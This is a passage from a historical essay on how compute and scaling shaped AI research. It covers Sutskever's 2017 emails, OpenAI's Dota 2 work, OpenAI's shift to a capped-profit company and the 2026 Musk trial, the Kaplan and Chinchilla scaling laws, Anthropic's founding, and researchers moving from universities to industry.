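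Then several groups learned to spread one experiment over hundreds of GPUs. In the usual method, every GPU holds a copy of the network and calculates how a different share of the training examples would change its parameters. The system averages the results and makes the same change to every copy. This saves time only if the GPUs can exchange results quickly and the network learns well from large batches of examples. Facebook had just trained an image network on 256 GPUs with almost no loss of efficiency. Sutskever estimated that a lab could now run an experiment 100 times larger than one machine could handle, in about the same time. A competitive lab therefore needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before.

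Sutskever overstated how sudden this was, since Coates and his colleagues had trained one network on 64 GPUs at Stanford in 2013. He also gave no calculation for the 95% figure. Later in 2017, Hestness and his colleagues at Baidu instead suggested searching for good designs in small experiments and leaving the large ones until the end.

Sutskever developed the argument on 12 July in an email headed "The business of building AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do. He wrote that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train, and he attributed this to human psychology. If an experiment takes longer, researchers can't keep the details in their heads and improve on them, and if it takes less time, they use a bigger model.

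The compute in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and by the time they run, so when time is limited, a larger run needs more or faster chips. Suppose a university has eight GPUs, which provide 80 GPU-days of work in ten days. An experiment 100 times larger would take them 1,000 days, or almost three years, but a company with 800 GPUs could finish it in ten days if the GPUs worked together perfectly. The university could in principle run the same experiment, but it would get the result too late to try another.

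### The ideas that were still missing

Sutskever thought AGI would take new ideas as well as fast hardware. He wrote that AI was no more a hardware game than physics was "a particle accelerator game", but that with slow computers "no amount of cleverness will result in AGI". He listed several things nobody knew how to make a system do: use its understanding of one thing to learn another, be curious, discover underlying causes as a scientist does, and adapt to unfamiliar situations.

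The list resembles the one from 2016, but his view of how researchers would find the ideas had changed. In 2016 he had relied on hiring the right people. Now he argued that if people had enough hardware to run the relevant experiments in 7 to 10 days, "history indicates that the right algorithms will be found". He still wanted more researchers, and wrote that OpenAI was short of "smart people trying out ideas". Moravec had made much the same case for faster machines in 1976.

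The appeal to history has the same weakness as the example of backpropagation. Faster machines made an old idea useful, but they may not produce new ones. In the same email, Sutskever also made three forecasts that did not come true on time. He expected robotics to be "completely solved" and AI to be consistently winning programming competitions within three years. He also expected OpenAI to solve the problem of adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a network, by the end of the following month.

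### The plan for 5,000 GPUs

The July email included estimates of how many GPUs the main labs had:

| Laboratory | GPUs, as Sutskever estimated in July 2017 |
|---|---|
| Google Brain | About 100,000 |
| Facebook AI Research | 15,000 to 20,000 |
| DeepMind | 50 per researcher for exploratory work, plus 5,000 rented from Google Brain for AlphaGo |
| OpenAI | 600, with a plan for 5,000 |

The figures for other labs are a competitor's guesses. If they were roughly right, Google Brain had more than 160 times as many GPUs as OpenAI, and would still have 20 times as many after the planned expansion. The added hardware would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year, which OpenAI's donors could afford.

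Sutskever expected hardware spending to grow exponentially every year, and thought OpenAI could build AGI "with less than $10B in hardware". He did not explain how he arrived at the $10B figure, which is more than 800 times the price of the planned cluster. He also hoped to overtake Google with special chips, and OpenAI discussed a merger with the chip start-up Cerebras.

### Dota 2

OpenAI's evidence in favor of large experiments came mostly from the video game Dota 2, in which two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each team can see only the part of the map near its own units. OpenAI started with a simpler one-on-one version and used reinforcement learning to train a program through games against itself.

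OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) includes a timeline of the program's progress. In May, a tester who ranked above only about 15% of players was still improving faster than the program. The program beat this tester in early June and first beat a semi-professional on 8 July. On 11 August, it beat Dendi, a former world champion, in front of an audience in Seattle.

When Sutskever wrote his June email, the program could beat only a poor player. He was impressed that a single experiment was using thousands of processor cores and that adding more still improved the results. In court nine years later, he and Altman linked the change of plan to the August victory, but the emails show that Sutskever's view of compute had changed before then.

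According to OpenAI, better algorithms and new features contributed to the victory along with compute. After a professional beat the program by buying an unusual item, OpenAI's staff also added that item to the list the program could use. Visitors to the Seattle event then played more than 1,000 games against the program and found three ways to beat it, including leading a growing crowd of computer-controlled creatures around the map until they wore down the program's tower.

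The full game was a better test of whether AI lacked ideas, because OpenAI had expected to need new ones. An action in the game may not bring a reward until many minutes later. In reinforcement learning, a reward *t* steps in the future usually counts for γ^*t* of its full value, where γ is slightly less than 1. OpenAI's program took 7.5 steps a second. With γ = 0.998, a reward loses half its value for every 46 seconds of delay, and with γ = 0.9997 it loses half for every five minutes. In the paper that introduced the program's training method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), this half-life was no more than half a second. Many researchers, including OpenAI's, believed that long games would require new methods such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, which divides a long task into smaller ones.

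They also planned to begin by imitating people and had downloaded 5.8 million expert games, but in the end they used no human games. By June 2018 their program for the full game, OpenAI Five, was beating amateur teams after training with a larger version of PPO on 256 GPUs and 128,000 processor cores. It played the equivalent of 180 years of games every day. OpenAI reported in *OpenAI Five* that the program had learned long-term planning "without fundamental advances, contrary to our own expectations". This is the project's best evidence for Sutskever's new view, because the researchers had expected to need a new idea and managed without one. They did need PPO, though, which OpenAI had developed only a year earlier. It was the first of several algorithms they considered to make any progress on the game.

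OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions, OG, by two games to none on 13 April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained the system over ten months, with up to 1,536 GPUs adjusting its parameters. OpenAI then let the public play against it, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. That figure counts as wins the 3,140 games that people abandoned, and without those games it won 99.0%.

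OpenAI Five played a restricted version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 characters, and hand-written rules decided which items it bought. Its designers also used their knowledge of the game to reward it for things like collecting resources. In a test on the one-on-one version, they rewarded the program only for winning. It learned about ten times more slowly and reached only semi-professional level, although they also gave it fewer machines. Their knowledge of the game apparently saved a good deal of computation.

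Other results in the paper also complicate Sutskever's argument:

- **Training time.** The program trained for 180 days, far longer than 7 to 10. Every week or two, the team changed the network or the game and used a technique they called "surgery" to transfer what the program had already learned. They could therefore keep improving a very long experiment without starting again, which Sutskever had thought too hard for people to do well.
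- **Returns to hardware.** In early training, using eight times as many machines made learning only about 2.5 times faster. The gain seemed to grow as the program improved.
- **Fresh data.** Using each piece of game data two or three times, instead of once, could halve the speed of learning. The group concluded that in early training good data "matters even more than compute consumed".
- **Experience.** After the match, the group trained a new program from scratch with the final code. It used a fifth of the compute and won more than 98% of its games against the program that had beaten OG. What the team had learned in ten months was worth about as much as five times the compute.

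Dota also suited this approach unusually well because, as with Go, OpenAI could produce as many games as it had machines to run them.

### "AI and Compute"

In May 2018 Amodei and his colleague Danny Hernandez looked for the same trend across the field by estimating the compute used to train well-known systems since AlexNet, the Toronto image network of 2012. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reports that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months and grown more than 300,000-fold. If it had doubled every two years, as in Moore's law, it would have grown only sevenfold.

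OpenAI's researchers estimated the computation used in training in two ways. The first was to count the operations. AlexNet needs 0.75 billion multiplications, each followed by an addition, to process one picture, or 1.5 billion operations. Training takes about three times as many because the program must also work out how to change the parameters. With 1.2 million pictures and 90 passes through them, the total is 4.5 × 10⁹ × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 90, or about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. The second way was to start from the hardware. AlexNet was trained on two GPUs, each with a top speed of 1.58 × 10¹² operations a second. Running them for five and a half days at a third of that speed gives almost the same total.

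The post's main chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, shows compute in petaflop/s-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each). The next table converts some of OpenAI's estimates to FLOP and adds the two Dota runs that Berner and colleagues describe.

| System | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Deep Speech 2 (2015) | 2–3 × 10¹⁹ |
| The first transformer (2017) | 8 × 10¹⁸ |
| OpenAI Five (2019) | 6.7 × 10²² |
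| OpenAI Five, trained again with the final code (2019) | 1.3 × 10²² |

Amodei and Hernandez thought that faster chips explained only part of the growth in compute, and that most of it came from researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. This agrees with what Sutskever had told Musk, but it does not show how much of the field's progress came from compute, because Amodei and Hernandez had deliberately chosen systems that used a lot of compute for their time.

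Amodei and Hernandez also listed important work that had needed very little compute. The transformer, on which OpenAI would build its language models, took less than a thousandth of the compute of either Dota run, an amount a university could have afforded. They wrote that massive compute was "certainly not a requirement" for important results. A later addition to the post recommended more public funding for academic research because some of that research was becoming so expensive.

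The trend could not continue for long at that rate. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, questioned how long experiments could keep growing so fast. By OpenAI's figures, the largest runs used hardware worth a few million dollars, and the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. If spending on the largest runs rose tenfold a year from $5 million, it would reach $1 trillion in a little over five years. Cheaper chips would delay this, but not indefinitely.

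### Talks about a company

By the summer of 2017 the founders were discussing how to pay for all this. Brockman reported on 13 July that Musk thought a non-profit had been right at the start but might no longer be, and that he and Sutskever agreed. A week later Brockman proposed turning OpenAI into a for-profit company for research and hardware from 2018. On the night of the victory over Dendi, Musk wrote that it was time for the next step and called the match "the triggering event".

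In late August, Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, wrote that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to raise much more than $100 million because they expected the data centre alone to cost that much.

The talks failed over control. Musk wanted most of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman told him that this could leave one person in charge of AGI. They said they would give up shares and personal control to keep working with him, but admitted that they had "allowed the idea of financial return" within two or three years to drive their decisions. Musk ended the discussions the same day and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

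For a few months OpenAI looked for other sources of money. It considered selling digital coins, but members of its safety team disliked the idea and Musk refused to support it. On 31 January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google".

That day Musk also received the clearest argument for scale in the correspondence, from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, Musk's car company. Karpathy suspected that compute was necessary for AGI and "possibly even sufficient". He thought the main algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s. He also argued that Google could copy any method OpenAI published and run it on more machines, so OpenAI might be helping Google for nothing. He suggested that OpenAI join Tesla and fund its work with the profits from cars.

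Karpathy's point about copying applies just as much to a university researcher who hopes to compete with a large company, but not to one who only wants to advance the field, since an idea still has an effect when Google copies it. OpenAI could copy ideas too, and later did so with the transformer, which came from Google.

OpenAI's leaders did not want to work at Tesla, and Musk left the board in February 2018. OpenAI said at the time that Tesla's growing focus on AI gave him a conflict of interest (Fortune, 2019). The emails suggest that he also left because he had not gained control of OpenAI and did not believe it could raise enough money. In December 2018 he wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

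### The capped-profit company and Microsoft

In January 2018 Brockman still wanted OpenAI to try its best to remain a non-profit. By April Altman was planning to offer investors shares with a fixed maximum return. OpenAI announced the resulting company in March 2019 in *OpenAI LP* (OpenAI, 2019). *OpenAI LP* explained that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power as well as new algorithms, and that OpenAI would need billions of dollars for cloud computing, staff and supercomputers.

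The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. The non-profit's board controlled the company, and only members without a financial stake could vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission. In a draft that Altman sent to Musk, OpenAI had been more direct about the reason for this structure, writing that it had not "been able to raise that much money as a nonprofit".

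Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Fortune noted that OpenAI had been at a disadvantage because it paid market rates for computing, while several rivals belonged to companies with their own cloud businesses. Vanian (2019) reported in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* that Altman did not think $1 billion would last and expected OpenAI to need more than any non-profit had ever obtained. Sutskever gave a similar explanation in a Stanford talk, STVP's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2024). He said he would have preferred OpenAI to stay a non-profit, but that large neural networks "need the compute, end of story".

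### Compute or money: the 2026 trial

Musk explained the change differently in his lawsuit, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. He contended that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into what ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) calls a "wealth machine" for insiders and Microsoft. Brockman faced questions about a $30 billion stake, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI co-founder under fire in court over $30bn stake* (2026). Sutskever's stake was worth about $7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026).

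Musk had demanded billions himself, so he could not easily argue that OpenAI had never needed the money. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports his testimony that he had supported a for-profit company but objected to it overshadowing the non-profit and enriching the founders. On this view, OpenAI did need the compute, but the founders used that need to justify an arrangement that made them rich.

Altman testified that a for-profit company was the only way to raise enough money (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*). Sutskever compared the effect of more computing to "the difference between an ant and a cat", and told the judge, "If there's no funding, there is no big computer" (AI News, *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*, 2026). Sutskever had helped to remove Altman briefly in 2023 and had since left OpenAI, so he was not simply defending an ally. But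 he still owned shares whose value might have suffered if Musk had won.

The emails from 2017 are better evidence than this testimony. Sutskever wrote about chips and the size of experiments seven years before the lawsuit, and before the founders had decided to form a company, so the founders did not invent the need for compute afterwards. Zilis recorded in September 2017 that Sutskever and Brockman thought they could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations. That would have paid for the 5,000 GPUs many times over, but not for $10 billion of hardware. The need for compute therefore explains why OpenAI wanted investors, but not how large a share the founders should have received. Their admission about financial return shows that money influenced them during the negotiations.

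On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not rule on whether the founders had betrayed the charity. Musk said he would appeal. People still dispute how far profit motivated the change, according to *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026).

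## Scaling laws and the founding of Anthropic, 2017 to 2021

Dario Amodei, Sutskever's colleague at OpenAI, also came to think that scale mattered most. He made a similar case in an internal document, which he dates to 2017 and calls "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". Over the next three years OpenAI tested the idea on language models by building GPT-2 and GPT-3 and measuring how prediction error falls as models grow. At the end of 2020 Amodei and several others who had done this work left, and soon started a rival company, Anthropic.

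### Amodei's "Big Blob" document

What outsiders know of the document comes from Amodei's memory. He told Patel in 2026 that it treated clever new techniques as fairly unimportant and listed the few things that did matter. He thinks there were seven, beginning with these five:

1. The amount of raw compute.
2. The quantity of data.
3. The quality of the data, which should also cover a broad range of material.
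4. The length of training.
5. An objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting the next word or reaching a goal in reinforcement learning.

The other two concerned normalisation and conditioning, which keep the numbers inside a network in a range where training stays stable.

Only compute, data quantity and training time are matters of scale. Researchers still have to choose the text, the objective and the ways of keeping training stable, and these choices can improve results a lot. Batch normalisation, for instance, was one of two changes that together improved Deep Speech 2 about as much as training on five times as much audio. So the hypothesis leaves more room for methods than its name suggests, as long as they help a network use more compute.

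The date of Amodei's document is a little uncertain. He said he wrote it just after GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's GPT series, came out, but OpenAI published GPT-1 in 2018. He also remembers his colleague Alec Radford working on GPT-1 in 2017, so he may have been thinking of an early version.

Amodei described how he reached this view in Patel's 2023 interview, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*. When he was new at Baidu, he tried simple changes, such as adding layers or training for longer, and saw steady gains. He assumed this was peculiar to speech until Sutskever told him that models in general "just want to learn". He then saw the same pattern in Dota and robotics. He thinks his job helped, because Baidu had asked him for the best possible speech recogniser and supplied plenty of data and GPUs, whereas a postdoctoral researcher has to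 make a name with a clever idea. In his case, working at a company with data and machines led to the belief in scale, rather than the other way round.

In 2019, he put the chance that scaling would lead to extremely capable AI at about 50%, which he thought was much higher than anyone else's estimate. Even after GPT-3, he wondered whether adding reinforcement learning might be more efficient than making models much larger.

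### GPT-2

GPT-1 needed extra training on labelled examples for each new task. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a larger model could do without this training. The paper argued that web pages already contain demonstrations of many tasks. For example, a writer may quote a French phrase and then give the English, and a model must learn some translation to predict such passages well.

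The group collected about 8 million web pages, or 40 gigabytes of text. To avoid junk, it took only pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and other users had approved. It then trained four transformers of different sizes, the largest called GPT-2. Without any extra training, GPT-2 beat the best published results on seven of the eight collections of text used to test it.

One test, LAMBADA, asks for the last word of a passage and is hard to pass without following the whole passage. The last column of this table divides each gain by the number of times the model doubled in size:

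| Parameters | Accuracy on LAMBADA | Gain per doubling in size |
|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 46.0% | |
| 345 million | 55.5% | 6.1 points |
| 762 million | 60.1% | 4.1 points |
| 1,542 million | 63.2% | 3.1 points |

Radford and his colleagues described performance across tasks as rising with the logarithm of model size, which would mean an equal gain for each doubling. On LAMBADA, however, the gains were shrinking. But even the largest model had not yet learned all it could from its training text, so a reader in 2019 could reasonably have concluded either that larger models would keep improving at the same rate or that the gains would diminish.

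Amodei told Midha that GPT-2 convinced him. He was struck that a model trained only to predict text could translate into French at all. Its translations were so bad that replacing each word from a dictionary might have worked almost as well, and some people saw it as a poor translation program.

### The scaling laws of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, replaced such impressions with measurements. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. As Hestness's group had found at Baidu, the loss followed a power law. For compute, the law is

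L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or about 0.89, which is a fall of 11%. A loss of 3.00 would drop to 2.67, then to 2.38 with a hundred times the compute and 2.12 with a thousand times. The group found similar laws for model size and data, each of which holds only when nothing else is in short supply:

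| Input | Exponent | Fall in loss from 10 times as much | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% | 9,000 times |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 20% | 1,500 times |
| Compute, divided in the best way | 0.050 | 11% | 1 million times |

A small fall in loss can reflect an important ability, so these returns may be better than they look. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen gives the example of a sentence that calls a woman named Janelle "he". Any reader would notice the mistake, but always choosing the right pronoun instead of guessing would lower a model's loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Some of the loss can never be removed, so an 11% cut in the total is a larger percentage cut in the part that a better model could remove.

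The shape of the network had little effect on its loss. A wide transformer with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design. This suggests that researchers could gain little by adjusting a transformer's proportions, though it is weaker evidence about entirely new designs.

Kaplan and his colleagues also worked out how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model about five times larger and about twice as much data. Data has the larger exponent, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss. Kaplan's group concluded that "big models may be more important than big data".

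The group noticed that its own formulas would eventually conflict. If data grew that slowly, a shortage of data would keep the loss above what the compute law predicted. The group expected the laws to fail by about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, though it thought this figure could be ten times too high or too low.

They had no theory that explained the scaling laws. They compared the laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking individual molecules, and hoped that someone would find an underlying theory, as physicists had for gases. Three years later Amodei still called scaling "almost entirely an empirical fact".

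### GPT-3

OpenAI soon extended the measurements. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. The largest, GPT-3, had almost the same design as GPT-2, so comparing the two comes close to isolating the effect of scale. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, by the usual approximation of six FLOP per parameter per token. Microsoft provided the machines, and Branwen put the cost at about $5 million.

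The loss continued to follow the power law, with only slight deviations, as compute increased another hundredfold. This tested the power law, because the trend could have flattened.

Some researchers had thought that language models would soon stop improving with scale. They pointed out that doubling the size of the best model had recently raised the top score on LAMBADA, a word-prediction benchmark, by only 1.5 points, and argued that expanding hardware and data "is not the path forward". GPT-3 scored 76% on the same benchmark, compared with 68% for the best earlier system.

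GPT-3 scored 86% when the group gave it a few solved examples beforehand. The examples were part of the text the model read and did not change its parameters. The smallest of the eight models did almost 20 points worse with examples than without, while GPT-3 did 10 points better, so the ability to use them depended on size.

GPT-3 beat specialised systems on some tests but not others. When given examples, it answered 71% of the questions in one general-knowledge test, against 68% for a system that had been trained on such questions and could look up documents. On questions people had typed into a search engine, GPT-3 scored only 29.9%, against 44.5% for the same specialised system.

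The researchers also worked on the data. They filtered 45 terabytes of compressed web text down to 570 gigabytes and trained the model more often on the sources they trusted. Training went through Wikipedia about 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered web pages. A programming error left some test questions in the training text, and the group could not afford to train the model again. They checked the effect and found it small for most tests.

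Amodei was most surprised that GPT-3 could write simple programs in Python. He estimated that Python made up between 0.1% and 1% of its training text, and nobody had selected the text to teach it programming. At a workshop described in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data.

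Nobody had predicted these abilities from the loss. Amodei compares the problem to weather forecasting, where averages are much easier to predict than the weather on a given day. GPT-3 therefore gave researchers more reason to expect loss to keep falling than to expect any particular ability to appear.

### How Chinchilla corrected the scaling laws

Other labs followed Kaplan's advice and built ever larger models while still training them on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that this wasted compute. The group, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models and estimated the best division of compute in three ways. One was to fit the formula

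L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains even with a perfect model, and the other two terms are the loss added by too small a model and too little training data. Training compute, C, is about 6ND, so with a fixed budget, a larger model must train on fewer tokens. Loss is lowest when N grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are about equal, that exponent is about one half, and model size and data should both grow with the square root of compute.

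The three methods gave exponents for model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with Kaplan's 0.73. With ten times the compute, the model and the dataset should therefore each be about three times larger.

Hoffmann and his colleagues attributed the difference partly to the training schedule in Kaplan's experiments. A training program adjusts the parameters by smaller and smaller amounts, and gets the best result if this schedule ends when the data does. Kaplan's group had used the same schedule for every model and measured the loss at points along the way, when the adjustments were still large. This made short runs look less effective than they could have been and biased the trend towards larger models. Many of the earlier models had also been very small, with fewer than 100 million parameters.

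DeepMind then tested the new rule. It trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| 62 varied tasks (BIG-bench) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| LAMBADA | 74.5% | 77.4% |

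Forecasters had expected the best MMLU score to reach only 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla was also a quarter of Gopher's size, so it needed roughly a quarter of the arithmetic to produce each word, a saving that came from better analysis rather than better chips.

However, the analysis itself took a lot of computing. In one of the three methods, the largest training runs used 3 × 10²¹ FLOP each, about 0.5% of Gopher's budget but at least 100 times what Baidu needed for Deep Speech 2.

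The new rule also largely removes the conflict Kaplan found. If data grows with the square root of compute, the loss under Kaplan's law for data falls with an exponent of 0.095 × 0.5, or about 0.048, which almost matches the 0.050 for compute. The predicted breakdown seems to have come mostly from the advice to add so little data.

The exact numbers warrant caution. DeepMind had only two large models to compare, and Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, which was more likely to include some of the test material. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, questioned the fitted formula and its margins of error. One of the published ranges for the exponent was only 0.001 wide, which is implausibly precise for a few hundred training runs. The main finding does not depend on this formula, because the other two methods gave nearly the same answer.

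The correction made data much more important to anyone who had taken Kaplan's paper to mean that model size was what mattered. Hoffmann estimated that a model as large as GPT-3 should train on about 3.7 trillion tokens, 12 times as many as GPT-3 did. By 2023 Amodei was explaining the square-root rule to investors.

### Why Google did not build GPT-3 first

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen argued that Google Brain and DeepMind had the hardware, money and people to build such a model, but did not believe in scaling as Sutskever and Amodei did. He thought Google Brain was too interested in practical products. DeepMind, in his account, expected to need the right algorithm for each of the brain's functions and would spend heavily only after finding one. OpenAI could never have beaten DeepMind at that approach, he argued, so it had little to lose by betting on larger models.

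Branwen expected the other labs to resist changing their minds until it was too late to overtake OpenAI. His evidence was that by 26 October 2020, 152 days after GPT-3, nobody had announced a comparable model with more than 17 billion parameters, a tenth of GPT-3's size.

Five months was too short a time to show much, because a lab must collect text, build software and train the model, and it may then delay publishing the result. Hoffmann's 2022 list of large models includes Google's LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters, and Gopher, which DeepMind had described in 2021. With Gopher, DeepMind passed GPT-3 in size within two years, and it then corrected OpenAI's scaling laws.

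Branwen was right that OpenAI moved first, and a difference in conviction is a good explanation, since Google had enough machines. But the essay gives little direct evidence of what researchers at Google believed, and Branwen was wrong about how long they would hold back. Branwen also called it unlikely that GPT-3 would set off an arms race. An editor's note from October 2025 reads "Roughly, yes" beside the question of whether it would.

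If Branwen was right about 2020, a researcher who wanted to work on scaling should have chosen a lab by how many chips it would commit to a single large model, not just by how many it had.

### Kaplan and the physicists

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study with Sam McCandlish, was a theoretical physicist at Johns Hopkins University. He listed both the university and OpenAI as affiliations on that paper and the GPT-3 paper, so he apparently started this work without giving up his academic post.

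OpenAI's computers made the study possible. At the group's standard settings, fully training its largest model would have taken about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than 2,000 times as much as training AlexNet took. Few physics departments could have paid for a series of such runs. The problem also suited a physicist because it involved finding simple laws that held over many orders of magnitude. Either the computing power or the problem could have attracted Kaplan, but the papers do not include his reasons for changing fields.

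Four of Anthropic's first seven co-founders had a background in physics. Amodei told Midha that in a field such as biology, people need years to learn what others have already discovered. AI was young and changing quickly, so he thought talented newcomers could often do better than specialists, whose knowledge might even hold them back. This is a reason to hire people who know little AI theory, but the people Anthropic chose still had years of training in another kind of theory. Kaplan became its chief science officer and in 2026 credited algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in what models can do.

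### Leaving OpenAI

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that his group left OpenAI at the end of 2020. According to Contrary Research, he had been vice president of research there, and his sister Daniela had been vice president of safety and policy. The other founders of Anthropic included Kaplan, McCandlish, Tom Brown, Benjamin Mann and Jack Clark, all co-authors of the GPT-3 paper.

In Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Amodei said the group had held two beliefs more strongly than most of their colleagues. They thought models would keep improving with more compute, almost without limit. They also thought scaling was not enough, because "you don't tell the models what their values are" by adding compute. He added that they trusted one another and wanted to work together.

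Belief in compute does not explain why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, because OpenAI's leaders shared that belief and had turned to investors largely to pay for more compute. OpenAI was already one of the best places in the world to build larger models, and by leaving, the founders gave up its machines and had to find money for their own.

Amodei and Brown were leaving a lab that had large amounts of compute, but they still thought compute on that scale was necessary and insisted on replacing it. When they told the investor Anjney Midha that they could probably get by with "like $500", Midha thought they meant $500,000, but Amodei meant $500 million.

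That leaves safety and trust as the more likely reasons for the break. OpenAI also employed safety researchers and said it took the subject seriously, so the disagreement was probably about how much weight to give safety and whom to trust to do that. Journalists have reported clashes between the Amodeis and Altman over OpenAI's direction and values. Dario Amodei's account is one-sided, and he gave it more than two years later, while promoting a competing product.

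The founders also stood to make money, and the possibility of owning a large share of a successful company may have made leaving easier. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion in June 2026, though nobody could have counted on that in 2020, when the group had neither a product nor a computing cluster.

### Does safety research need the largest models?

Anthropic's founders were worried about the dangers of AI, but they chose to build models rather than start an institute to study other people's. Amodei's reason is that safety methods have to be tried out, and many work only with very capable models.

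One example he gave Patel in 2023 was debate, in which two models argue opposite sides of a question to help a person judge the answer. He and his colleagues at OpenAI wrote about such methods in 2018, but the models of the time could not argue coherently enough for anyone to test the methods properly. Anthropic's "constitutional AI" also needs a capable model, because one copy of the model judges another copy's answers against written principles, and Anthropic then trains the model on the results.

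Amodei accepts that people can invent safety methods without large models, but he regards this as a small part of the work, which he thinks is mostly finding out what goes wrong in practice. He also told Midha that theorists who had worked on safety separately from AI development had not been very successful, though he conceded that others might think this unfair. His argument against pure theory in safety is close to Moravec's argument against it in AI, with capable models in place of fast computers.

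Amodei also hopes that a company at the frontier can set an example that others feel pressure to copy, and he calls this a "race to the top".

The main objection is that such a company also speeds up the race it is worried about. It adds a competitor, attracts investment and trains people who may later work elsewhere. Even its safety research can have this effect. Amodei told Midha that studying how models work internally often suggests ways to make them better or more efficient.

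The strength of this objection depends partly on what would have happened otherwise. If Google was about to scale up anyway, the people who built GPT-3 made powerful AI arrive only slightly sooner. If Branwen was right that Google lacked conviction, they may have given Google that conviction. Branwen's essay quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought that the most important secret of the atomic bomb was that one could be built. GPT-3 and the scaling laws revealed the equivalent secret about large language models, along with much of the method. Anthropic's founders did this work at OpenAI before starting their own company, so their responsibility for it does not depend on how carefully Anthropic has behaved since.

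Amodei does not deny the trade-off. When Patel asked how Anthropic could keep up once a training run cost $10 billion, he said that if staying at the frontier cost too much, the company should stop and see what it could learn from weaker models, though he doubted this would be worth much. He also hoped that governments might slow everyone down if the dangers became serious. Anthropic found the money, but a company that depends on large investments may struggle to choose to fall behind.

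Some employees have concluded that the bargain failed. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and left the industry. The State of AI reported that he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards superintelligence. Anthropic's head of alignment science publicly agreed with him the next day.

The argument also supports using large models better than it supports building them. Outside researchers can test some safety methods on released models, and can study the internal workings of models whose parameters are public. Amodei himself said that research on internal workings had perhaps made the most progress without frontier models, but that strong models were becoming useful there too. Researchers who need to change how a company trains its newest model, or to examine it before release, have a much better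 reason to work inside the company.

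## The wider movement from universities to companies

Hinton, Ng and Amodei could have worked almost anywhere, so their reasons for joining companies may not apply to the thousands of less famous researchers who did the same. Employment records show what kinds of employer these researchers went to and how much they earned. Surveys show how much compute academics have and whether a shortage might make them leave.

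### Where people with new doctorates go

In a 2023 article in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured how far companies had come to dominate AI research. Almost 70% of people who earned AI doctorates at North American universities in 2020 went to work in industry, compared with 21% in 2004. According to Eastwood's summary of the article for MIT Sloan, companies also produced 96% of the largest AI models, and their models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones.

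The 29-fold difference is in the number of parameters in image-recognition models in 2021. Ahmed and his colleagues used parameters as a rough stand-in for compute, but the difference in compute was probably greater, because larger models usually train on more data. If data had grown in proportion to model size, as Hoffmann's group recommends for language models, companies would have used 841 times (29 × 29) as much compute.

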